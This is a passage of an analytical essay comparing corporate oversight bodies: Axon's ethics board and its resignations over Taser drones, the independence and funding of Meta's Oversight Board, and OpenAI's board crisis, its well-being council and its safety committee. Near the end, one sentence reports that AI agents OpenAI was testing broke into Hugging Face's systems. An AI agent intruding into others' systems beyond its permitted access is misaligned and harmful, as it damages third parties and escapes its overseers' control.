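Jordan, by then called Jordan-McBride, resigned even though she had voted for the police pilot. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and like an emotional response that nobody had thought through. None of the three former police leaders who had joined the board in 2020 and 2021 signed the statement, although some of them may have left before then.

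Axon paused the Taser drone project at about the time of the resignations. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, the day before the resignations became public, while Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, dates it to the Monday. Either way, Smith already knew that some members were leaving when he announced the pause, because he called it unfortunate that they had chosen to withdraw before Axon could address their technical questions.

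### Smith's argument against a more powerful board

On Friday 3 June, between the announcement and the resignations, Smith took questions on Reddit. Protocol quotes his explanation of why the board could only advise. "The purpose of this board is to bring in police-skeptical view points," he wrote. He argued that if the board could govern the company, Axon, which makes tools for police, would have to appoint more people with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the board's purpose.

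This is probably correct as a prediction about companies. Few chief executives would let a panel of sceptics veto their products, so a chief executive who had to create a binding board would choose friendlier members. Critics may therefore find it easier to get a seat on a body with less power. The same trade-off appeared at Google, where a stronger council would have made Kay Coles James's seat matter more.

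The argument is less convincing as a defence of what Axon did that week. Smith was explaining why the board had no veto, which its members had accepted from the start. They objected that he had not consulted them. Axon could have kept the same sceptical members, waited a month for their report, published a reply and then built the drone against their advice, without giving them any governing rights. Smith's wording also presupposes that scepticism about the police is the opposite of caring about public safety, although the eight who voted against the pilot thought that Taser drones might make the public less safe.

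### What happened after the board disbanded

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, published a year later, shows that outsiders could learn much less about the council than about the old board. An Axon executive vice president led the council, which advised on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports from it and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon would not make council members available for interviews or say directly whether they were advising on the armed drones. The old board's reports were also gone from Axon's website, although the Policing Project kept copies on its own.

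The old board's members helped choose their colleagues, published their conclusions and could speak to journalists. The council may have given good advice in private, but the new arrangement gave the public much less reason to believe anyone was contesting Axon's plans.

Smith had not given up on the drone. In January 2023, as the former members prepared to publish their report, he announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and a long way off. In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. Some of these carried a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

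By September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale. It told The Markup that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public. That sounds closer to the police use the board had studied than to the plan for schools. Axon also claimed that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis when asked.

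The resignations did not end the project, but they very likely helped to pause it in June 2022. A week of argument from inside had failed, and Axon paused the project within days of the members' decision to leave. It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the delay after that, because Axon was also facing public ridicule, EFF had urged people to challenge Smith on Reddit, and flying a weapon through a school is a difficult engineering problem. The school plan might have faded even if all twelve members had stayed.

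By resigning, the nine members gave up early access to products under development, and with it the chance to change a design before Axon had spent much money on it. Axon still had outside critics, among them journalists, campaigners and a foundation that put forward a shareholder proposal to end the drone programme, but none of them had that access. The nine could have kept it by staying, but Axon had just shown that it would act without them when its chief executive felt strongly enough, and their presence would have made the drone plan look somewhat more respectable. Friedman said that people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to him afterwards to say he had been right both to do the work and to stop when he did.

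The board's absence mattered again when Axon returned to face recognition. Techdirt had warned in 2022 that a company free to override its board on drones was equally free to reverse its decision about body cameras. In December 2025, when the board had been gone for more than three years, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of facial recognition with Axon's technology. The board's 2019 advice had left room for the technology to improve, so the trial did not necessarily contradict it. But the board had intended to judge for itself whether face recognition had become accurate and fair enough to reconsider. It had also wanted evidence of real benefits first, and an open, democratic process in any place that adopted the technology.

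## Is Meta's Oversight Board independent of the company that pays for it?

Axon's ethics board had only the company's promises to rely on. Meta gave its Oversight Board firmer protection by putting the board's money in a trust, giving up the power to dismiss members and agreeing to obey their rulings on individual posts. Members can therefore overrule Meta on a post without risking their seats. But Meta still largely decides which subjects reach the board and whether it will have money in a few years.

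### The trust and the members

Facebook, as Meta was then called, created the board in response to a series of scandals. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company should not settle so many important questions about speech and safety alone.

In October 2019 Meta created the Oversight Board Trust in Delaware. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back the money it has paid in, and the trustees can spend it only on the board's work. The trust owns a separate company that employs the staff and contracts with the members, so nobody on the board works for Meta.

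Meta chooses the trustees under the Oversight Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). There are three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. According to the board's *How We Are Governed*, the individuals include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The trustees confirm new board members and, with the board's co-chairs, approve its budget, but they have no say in cases.

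Meta and the Oversight Board's first co-chairs recruited the original members together. In 2023 the board announced that Meta was withdrawing from recruitment. A committee of members now screens candidates and the whole board votes on them. The individual trustees then have 30 days to appoint or reject those who win the vote. Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. The board once expected to have 40 members and later settled on 26, but by July 2026 it had only 20 (Oversight Board, 2026).

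The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. This is strong protection, but the code's grounds for disqualification include anything that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which is vague enough to worry an outspoken member.

### What the board can decide

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta has 15 days to take the case to the board. If a committee of board members accepts it, staff assign it to a panel of five members, chosen mostly at random, with at least one from the region the post affects. Every panellist must vote. The written decision includes any dissenting views, and a majority of the full board can send a draft to a new panel. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them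 the same way if it has the technical capacity.

These rules make gridlock unlikely, because five people who cannot abstain will always produce a majority when choosing between keeping a post and removing it. They also limit what a faction could do. Suppose four of the 20 members were sharp critics and staff drew panels entirely at random. At least one critic would sit on 11,136 of the 15,504 possible panels (72 per cent), but critics would have a majority, and so be able to decide a case by themselves, on only 496 (about 3 per cent).

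The board can also attach policy recommendations to a ruling. Meta may reject them but must respond publicly within 60 days. The board can write policy advisory opinions on broader questions, but only when Meta asks for them, and these are not binding either.

Much of Meta's business lies outside this system. Members cannot review private messages, anything on WhatsApp, or posts in Facebook's marketplace and dating service. They also cannot review product design or ranking, which determines the posts people see first, because an appeal has to concern a decision about particular content. Members can raise these matters in a recommendation, but they need a suitable case first. Paolo Carozza, a law professor who is now a co-chair, told Engadget that this requirement made it hard for them to examine the closure of Meta's US fact-checking programme.

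The board cannot expand its remit without Meta's permission. In 2025, Meta let it review an account ban for the first time. The members upheld the ban but criticised how the company handles such cases. The bylaws prevent Meta from removing a power it has granted unless two-thirds of the members agree.

### Why few of Meta's sharpest critics are members

Most members are jurists, academics, journalists and former officials. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, one of the original co-chairs, is a former prime minister of Denmark, and her colleague Michael McConnell is a former US federal judge. Khaled Mansour, who became a co-chair in April 2026, has worked for three decades on human rights, conflict and journalism.

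The conflict-of-interest rules keep out some of Meta's most determined opponents. People who are suing the company cannot serve, nor can their lawyers. Meta says that former employees are ineligible, which excludes any whistleblower who worked there. Employees of an advocacy group that regularly comments on Meta's policies may join, but they must disclose the job and, "when appropriate", step aside from matters that involve the group's interests or positions. The trustees need Meta's consent to change any of these rules.

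There is a respectable reason for the board's membership exclusions, which also apply to current Meta employees. A judge who had campaigned against one of the parties in a case would be expected to step aside. But Meta provided the fund that pays the board's members, and judges are not usually paid by one of the parties.

The work probably discourages more critics than the rules do. Members decide cases "in accordance with Meta's content policies and values", so they must accept, at least for the job, that Meta may set those policies. They must keep their deliberations secret and speak about decisions only through joint statements. Someone who thinks Facebook's business model is the problem would gain little from spending years on individual posts. Some of the board's opponents formed a rival body instead, the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

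### The board's record, and who counts it

The board had published more than 200 decisions and 317 recommendations by early December 2025, according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an assessment by the technology newsletter Platformer. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of that month, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The decisions cover a tiny fraction of the millions of requests the board has received, and many took months.

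Meta has agreed to at least some change in response to 75 per cent of the Oversight Board's recommendations, according to a board figure cited in Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta publishes its own account of its progress every six months. Both organisations look better when the percentage is high, and the board needs data from Meta to check whether the company has kept its commitments. Platformer has reported that Meta does not always supply that data. "At least some change" is also an easy standard to meet, and the percentage gives a clearer notification the same weight as a new policy on political speech.

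Some changes are easier to verify. Meta agreed to tell users which rule they broke when it removes their posts. It also reported that, following the board's guidance, it now nearly always notifies users when it restricts their posts for violating local law after a government complaint.

The board's most damaging intervention for Meta probably concerned Palestinian content. In 2021 a user in Egypt appealed after Facebook removed an Al Jazeera report he had shared about a threat by Hamas's armed wing. Facebook restored the post once the board took up the case, so the binding part of the ruling required almost nothing of the company. But the board also recommended that an independent organisation examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and that Facebook publish the results. The company commissioned the study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility.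 Meta eventually acknowledged that its excessive moderation in 2021 had had an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression.

Few companies would volunteer an admission like that, and Meta made it in response to a recommendation it could have refused. Carozza told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves. He thinks they matter when members use them to press the company about wider problems. Members can do this effectively only while Meta is willing to accept that pressure.

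### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, loosen its rules on hate speech and look less actively for many kinds of violation. The new rules allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. He had reportedly decided on the changes after visiting President-elect Donald Trump, and had consulted only a handful of people at Meta.

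Meta did not consult the Oversight Board about the changes, which included replacing its fact-checking, and a co-chair later said they had come as a surprise. The Meta civil rights advisory group (2025), a separate panel of outside experts, wrote to Zuckerberg that its members were "shocked and disappointed" that he had not consulted them either. In its much milder first statement, the Oversight Board said that many Americans had seen the old fact-checking as politically biased, "rightly or wrongly", and that it looked forward to working with Meta on the replacement.

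Members then used the little leverage they had. They already had four open hate speech cases, and Carozza told Engadget (*The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*) that they had delayed their decisions so that they could question Meta about the new rules. When they ruled in April, they criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying whether it had first studied the effects on human rights.

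A divided board agreed with Meta that two videos showing people harassing transgender women could stay up. It recommended that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, and that it identify how its policy changes might harm LGBT people, reduce those risks and report on its progress. The board also wanted Meta to let users name someone to report bullying on their behalf, and to make fewer errors in handling such reports. According to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*, the company committed to none of these recommendations and said it was "assessing feasibility", including for the removal of the word.

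Meta's answer satisfied its duty to respond, which requires a reply but not a decision. In July, the women's advocacy group UltraViolet (2025) circulated a letter in which civil society organisations cited that answer as evidence that the board "functions more as a public relations tool" than as an independent check.

### The funding dispute of 2026

Meta initially paid $130 million into the trust and announced another $150 million in 2022. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, it pledged in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three more years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish members for a ruling by taking back money it has given, but it can decline to give more. Under the bylaws, Meta promised to fund the trust for at least six years, a period that ended in October 2025 if it began when Meta created the trust. After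 that, the trustees have to ask for money, and Meta uses their reports on the board's effectiveness to decide how much to give.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed", but a source said Meta had handed over only half of the money for 2028.

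The board had been looking for work outside Meta. Some AI companies had privately signalled interest in its services, and since the previous autumn it had been asking Meta to approve the changes to its legal documents that this work would require. When the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, the board also published a long analysis by its member Suzanne Nossel, who argued that Claude needed outside oversight too.

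Meta had not agreed to the changes when Engadget reported on the talks that month. It had some legitimate reasons for caution, since board members have had years of confidential briefings about its systems and might now advise its competitors. Yet it had readily amended the documents when the trust wanted to fund a new body for settling content disputes in Europe. Whatever Meta's motive, withholding consent prevents the board from gaining a second customer, which would have made it less dependent on Meta.

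On 28 May Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, announced additional funding to keep the board running through 2028. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. This is less than half of what Meta pledged in 2024 to give every year. Carozza said Meta would continue to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations, and praised Meta's "leadership" in supporting independent scrutiny. He did not announce funding beyond 2028 or permission for the board to work for AI companies. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, described whether the board may do such work as still an open question.

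### Is the board captured?

Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that Meta's funding limits members' willingness to push back, because for many of them the job is "just a very nice paycheck". The newsletter also noted that the board had not commented in 2025 on reports that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, or on reports that the company had projected $16 billion in revenue for 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this reporting.

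Meta benefits from the board's reputation. In her report for the company, Turner called the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" that regulators increasingly look to. If a narrow remit keeps members away from the most profitable parts of the business, Meta gets this credit while giving up little. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, calls the board a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator".

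The board's defenders can point to its published decisions. Before the board existed, Meta made most of these choices privately, with little or no public explanation. Klonick, who gave the board a reluctant C, found its reasoning more thoughtful and rigorous than she had expected. She also credited it with giving civil society groups a formal way to be heard, when before they had needed to know someone at Facebook.

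The silences may also have an innocent explanation, because the board had modelled itself on a court, and courts do not comment on matters that nobody has brought before them. Carozza said this habit had "constrained us" and that members should speak more generally. The habit would also have suited anyone who wanted to avoid annoying Meta, so the silence of 2025 fits both explanations.

The board's behaviour since the funding scare is a better test of its independence. After April 2026, when members knew that Meta might let the board close, the co-chairs twice criticised the company in public without waiting for a case. If members were afraid of losing the money, they should have become quieter.

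In September Meta was preparing to test Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the company might eventually replace professional fact-checkers with the notes. Meta had asked the board for an advisory opinion on expanding the system, and the board's co-chairs acknowledged that Meta was following their advice to test carefully. But the Oversight Board (2026) said it had not received the first report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. It urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checking.

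In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs objected to "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had wrongly taken action against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterms, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during an election campaign. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not put No Kings accounts in cross-check, a programme that gives important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. It also said Meta had still not published the measures of how well its election work performs that the board had called for after Brazil's 2022 election.

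These statements are evidence against the claim that Meta has bought the members' silence. But they are fairly safe criticisms, because they concern content moderation, which Meta created the board to discuss, and none threatened much revenue. So far, the members seem to speak independently about posts and policies. Their dependence shows more in the limits on what they can take up and in Meta's freedom to leave a request unmet for more than three years.

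### Why has nobody walked out?

Critics have asked the members to resign at least twice. In July 2020, before the board had heard a case, Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) told the five US members to demand real authority or "walk away". Two of them, McConnell and the law professor Evelyn Aswad, were still on the board more than five years later. In February 2025 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 organisations and individual advocates, called for a mass resignation over the January changes, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

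No member appears to have resigned publicly in protest. Jamal Greene, a co-chair, left in January 2023, and the board gave no reason when it announced his replacement. Maina Kiai left that year to work on other projects. Aswad left in April 2026 "for personal reasons", according to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*. Organisations rarely mention disputes when they announce departures, so someone may have left in anger without saying so, though a silent protest puts no public pressure on Meta.

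Meta's board may have selected more moderate people than Axon's board, most of which resigned within days of the school drone announcement. Candidates for Meta's board must win over a majority of the existing members and then the trustees, and must be willing to apply Meta's policies, so the most combative people are likely to drop out along the way.

Other differences between the two boards could produce the same result. Axon had promised to consult its board about risky technologies, whereas Meta had never promised to consult the Oversight Board before changing a policy. Axon's members also gave up little money by leaving, because their pay was modest. On Meta's board, members had users waiting for decisions that Meta would have to obey. Carozza argued that if everyone resigned, "the only people who would lose are Meta's end users", which could persuade even someone with no moderate leanings.

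A walkout by board members might not have hurt Meta much. In 2020, when the company feared regulation, losing its new board would have embarrassed it. By 2025 the government in Washington was friendlier, and in 2026 Meta was discussing whether to stop paying for the board. If members had resigned by then, Meta might not have had to make that decision.

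## What happened when OpenAI's directors and advisers opposed the company?

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, OpenAI's directors had power over who ran the company. In November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. About two years later, a council of outside advisers with no formal power opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway, then shelved the plan. Both disputes ended the way most staff and investors seem to have wanted.

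### The board's authority in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But she also said it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

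By late 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three directors, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner, were from outside the company. OpenAI (2021) had introduced Toner as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University, and Brockman had praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". The company had therefore chosen her partly because she worried about AI, but she was not campaigning to stop it.

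### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Two years later, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

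Directors of an ordinary company would have good reason not to praise a competitor in print. But Toner's duty was to a mission that concerned all of humanity, and a director who thinks a rival is behaving more responsibly might reasonably want people to know. She could also have raised the comparison only with her colleagues. Whoever was right, her published criticism put her board seat at risk, even though OpenAI had appointed her for her views on risk.

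The paper probably did not cause Altman's dismissal. Sutskever disliked the paper but later worked with Toner against Altman because of complaints about how Altman ran the company.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. For example, the directors learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

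Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When the three outside directors asked for it, he wrote them a 52-page memo alleging that Altman lied to his executives and set them against one another. He thought the directors should fire Altman. He didn't show Altman the memo because he expected him to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

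The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He regretted the "misunderstandings" and called his dismissal "an incredible betrayal".

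OpenAI's lawyers also raised doubts about the directors' independence. They asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with personal ties to Anthropic's founders. Sutskever confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a merger in 2023 and recalled other directors supporting it. In a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said she had not arranged the board's call with Anthropic and disputed that any director other than Sutskever had favoured a merger.

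Sutskever's testimony weakened the directors' case in other ways. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of his screenshots, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked her claims with the other executives they concerned. One was that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the review had taken place. He did not withdraw the allegation, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

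The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but criticised them for acting without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

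The review and the testimony make it hard to describe the crisis simply as a fight between safety advocates and a reckless company. But the directors' complaint did bear on safety, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. The trial did not settle who was right about the dismissal, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed those claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

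### The revolt and Altman's return

More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. His offer made the employees' threat credible because they could leave without losing their work. The directors risked being left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

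Some of the people who wanted Altman back did not trust him. Murati testified that he had been "creating chaos", but she also wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she had signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever signed it too, hoping to save the company. The directors had therefore lost the support of both Sutskever, who wrote the memo, and Murati, who supplied its evidence.

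Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her position was coherent, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity should not preserve a company that harms humanity. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work outside the nonprofit's authority. Sutskever thought destroying OpenAI at that point would definitely not have served the mission.

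Hirschman's argument about exit helps explain why the directors lost. OpenAI could not function without its employees, so their threat to leave gave them more power than the directors had. The directors' departure did the company little harm by comparison.

Altman returned with "a more favorable board", according to *Larry Summers … just joined OpenAI's board* (Confino, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, became chair of the new board, and the economist Larry Summers joined it. Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that Altman had made his return conditional on replacing the old board, with Nadella approving the new one. Altman replied that the outgoing directors had rehired him and appointed their successors. This is formally correct, but they did so while most of the staff were threatening to leave.

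Toner and McCauley, the two women most publicly identified with concerns about risk, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had probably asked him to write the memo, but D'Angelo, who had also opposed Altman, kept his seat. In March 2024, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three directors with experience of running large organisations (OpenAI, 2024). Campbell testified that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

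Altman later called the episode a governance failure. He said on a podcast in 2024 that the board could legally dismiss him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

### Advisers on well-being

OpenAI's council of advisers had far less authority than its directors. OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* and asked it to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

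The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI picked them for their expertise, and none of the biographies it published describes a campaigner against ChatGPT. They included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor who studies technology and mental health. OpenAI had already consulted many members informally, for example about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

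Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had not known the announcement was coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

The company briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and every member opposed it. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to get access. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to proceed despite their concerns.

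Nine members of Axon's ethics board had resigned after Axon announced a product against their advice, but no one is reported to have left OpenAI's council, which continued its other work. In late February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described working with council members on a feature that would let adults name someone to contact if they needed support, but it did not mention adult mode.

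### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

OpenAI had first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch without setting a new date, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. It also acknowledged internal concerns and technical difficulties, but said the feature was still coming.

The Wall Street Journal then made the advisers' opposition public. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company now wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

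This last explanation is the best evidence that the advisers had some influence, because emotional attachment was one of their two main objections in January. But OpenAI's employees had raised similar concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Some also doubted that the project suited a company whose mission was to benefit humanity.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought this objection might have been decisive. The company was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In the week it shelved adult mode, it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

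The product also had serious technical faults. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers tried to reverse this, the models sometimes produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. At one point, the system for estimating users' ages classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its age checks met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect.

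OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer projects. It announced the closure of its video generator, Sora, in the same week, and investors reportedly wanted it to focus on a combined chat and coding product for businesses. OpenAI might therefore have set adult mode aside even if the council had approved it.

The advisers' objections were not enough by themselves, since OpenAI heard them in January and carried on. They may have strengthened the position of employees who already had doubts. Once the warning was public, OpenAI would also have found it harder to defend a launch that went badly, particularly in court. But this is a guess about the company's reasoning, and the age checks and illegal content alone would probably have caused a long delay. The council's members got the outcome they wanted, and their advice perhaps made it somewhat more likely.

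### Power, advice and the people a company depends on

The directors tried to remove a chief executive whom most of the staff wanted to keep, while the advisers opposed one feature that had little commercial value, so we can't conclude from these cases that advice works better than power. If the council had unanimously asked OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT itself, the company would almost certainly have refused.

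The disputes also differed in who agreed with the opponents. In 2023 employees and OpenAI's largest investor sided against the directors. In 2026 people inside the company shared many of the advisers' concerns, and some investors had reached the same conclusion for financial reasons. Google's employees had similarly decided the fate of ATEAC without having a seat on it. Even an oversight body with the legal power to act therefore needs to persuade the people whose work and money the company depends on. OpenAI's directors barely tried to do this: they prepared in secret, which may have kept Altman from organising against them, but then gave staff almost no reasons for their decision.

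The council's unanimity also shows that an organisation can get firm opposition without appointing opponents. As in the earlier example of the friendly reviewer, a rejection is more informative when it comes from someone who usually approves. A sharp critic might have made the same objections in October, but OpenAI would have found them easier to dismiss as hostility than a warning from people it had chosen and whose advice it had been using.

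### Who oversees OpenAI now?

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing its directors. When those directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct authority over risky products. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined it in 2024. At the time, according to OpenAI, Altman was also a member and the committee's job was to make recommendations. Altman left later that year. Kolter now chairs the committee, which can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release.

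The committee has used this power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused others. He said the company had not pushed back. That is a better result than the old board got from its one attempt to use its largest power, and it suggests that management may accept delays more readily than dismissals. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the delays may have been minor.

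Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources it needs, because its members are part-time directors and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated oversight staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. It also pointed to Taylor's testimony that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions.

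The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors, including Altman. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added the CEOs of Nubank and BNY, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Nubank and BNY are significant OpenAI customers.

Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September, comes closest to being a critic on the board. Ammon News reported his appointment under the headline *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He wants developers to slow down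 where necessary, but said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

Christiano is therefore close to being a sharp critic of the technology, but not of the company. No known campaigner against OpenAI sits on either board or on the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This arrangement appears to satisfy a condition of the restructuring, which required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Unlike most of his colleagues, Christiano therefore has no duty to the company's shareholders.

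He has one vote on a Foundation board of about eleven, so his influence will depend mostly on the safety committee and on how well he persuades people. The committee has not yet had to show publicly that it can stop a release that staff and investors badly want. Stopping a release may become harder, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that the committee's powers would survive the sale.

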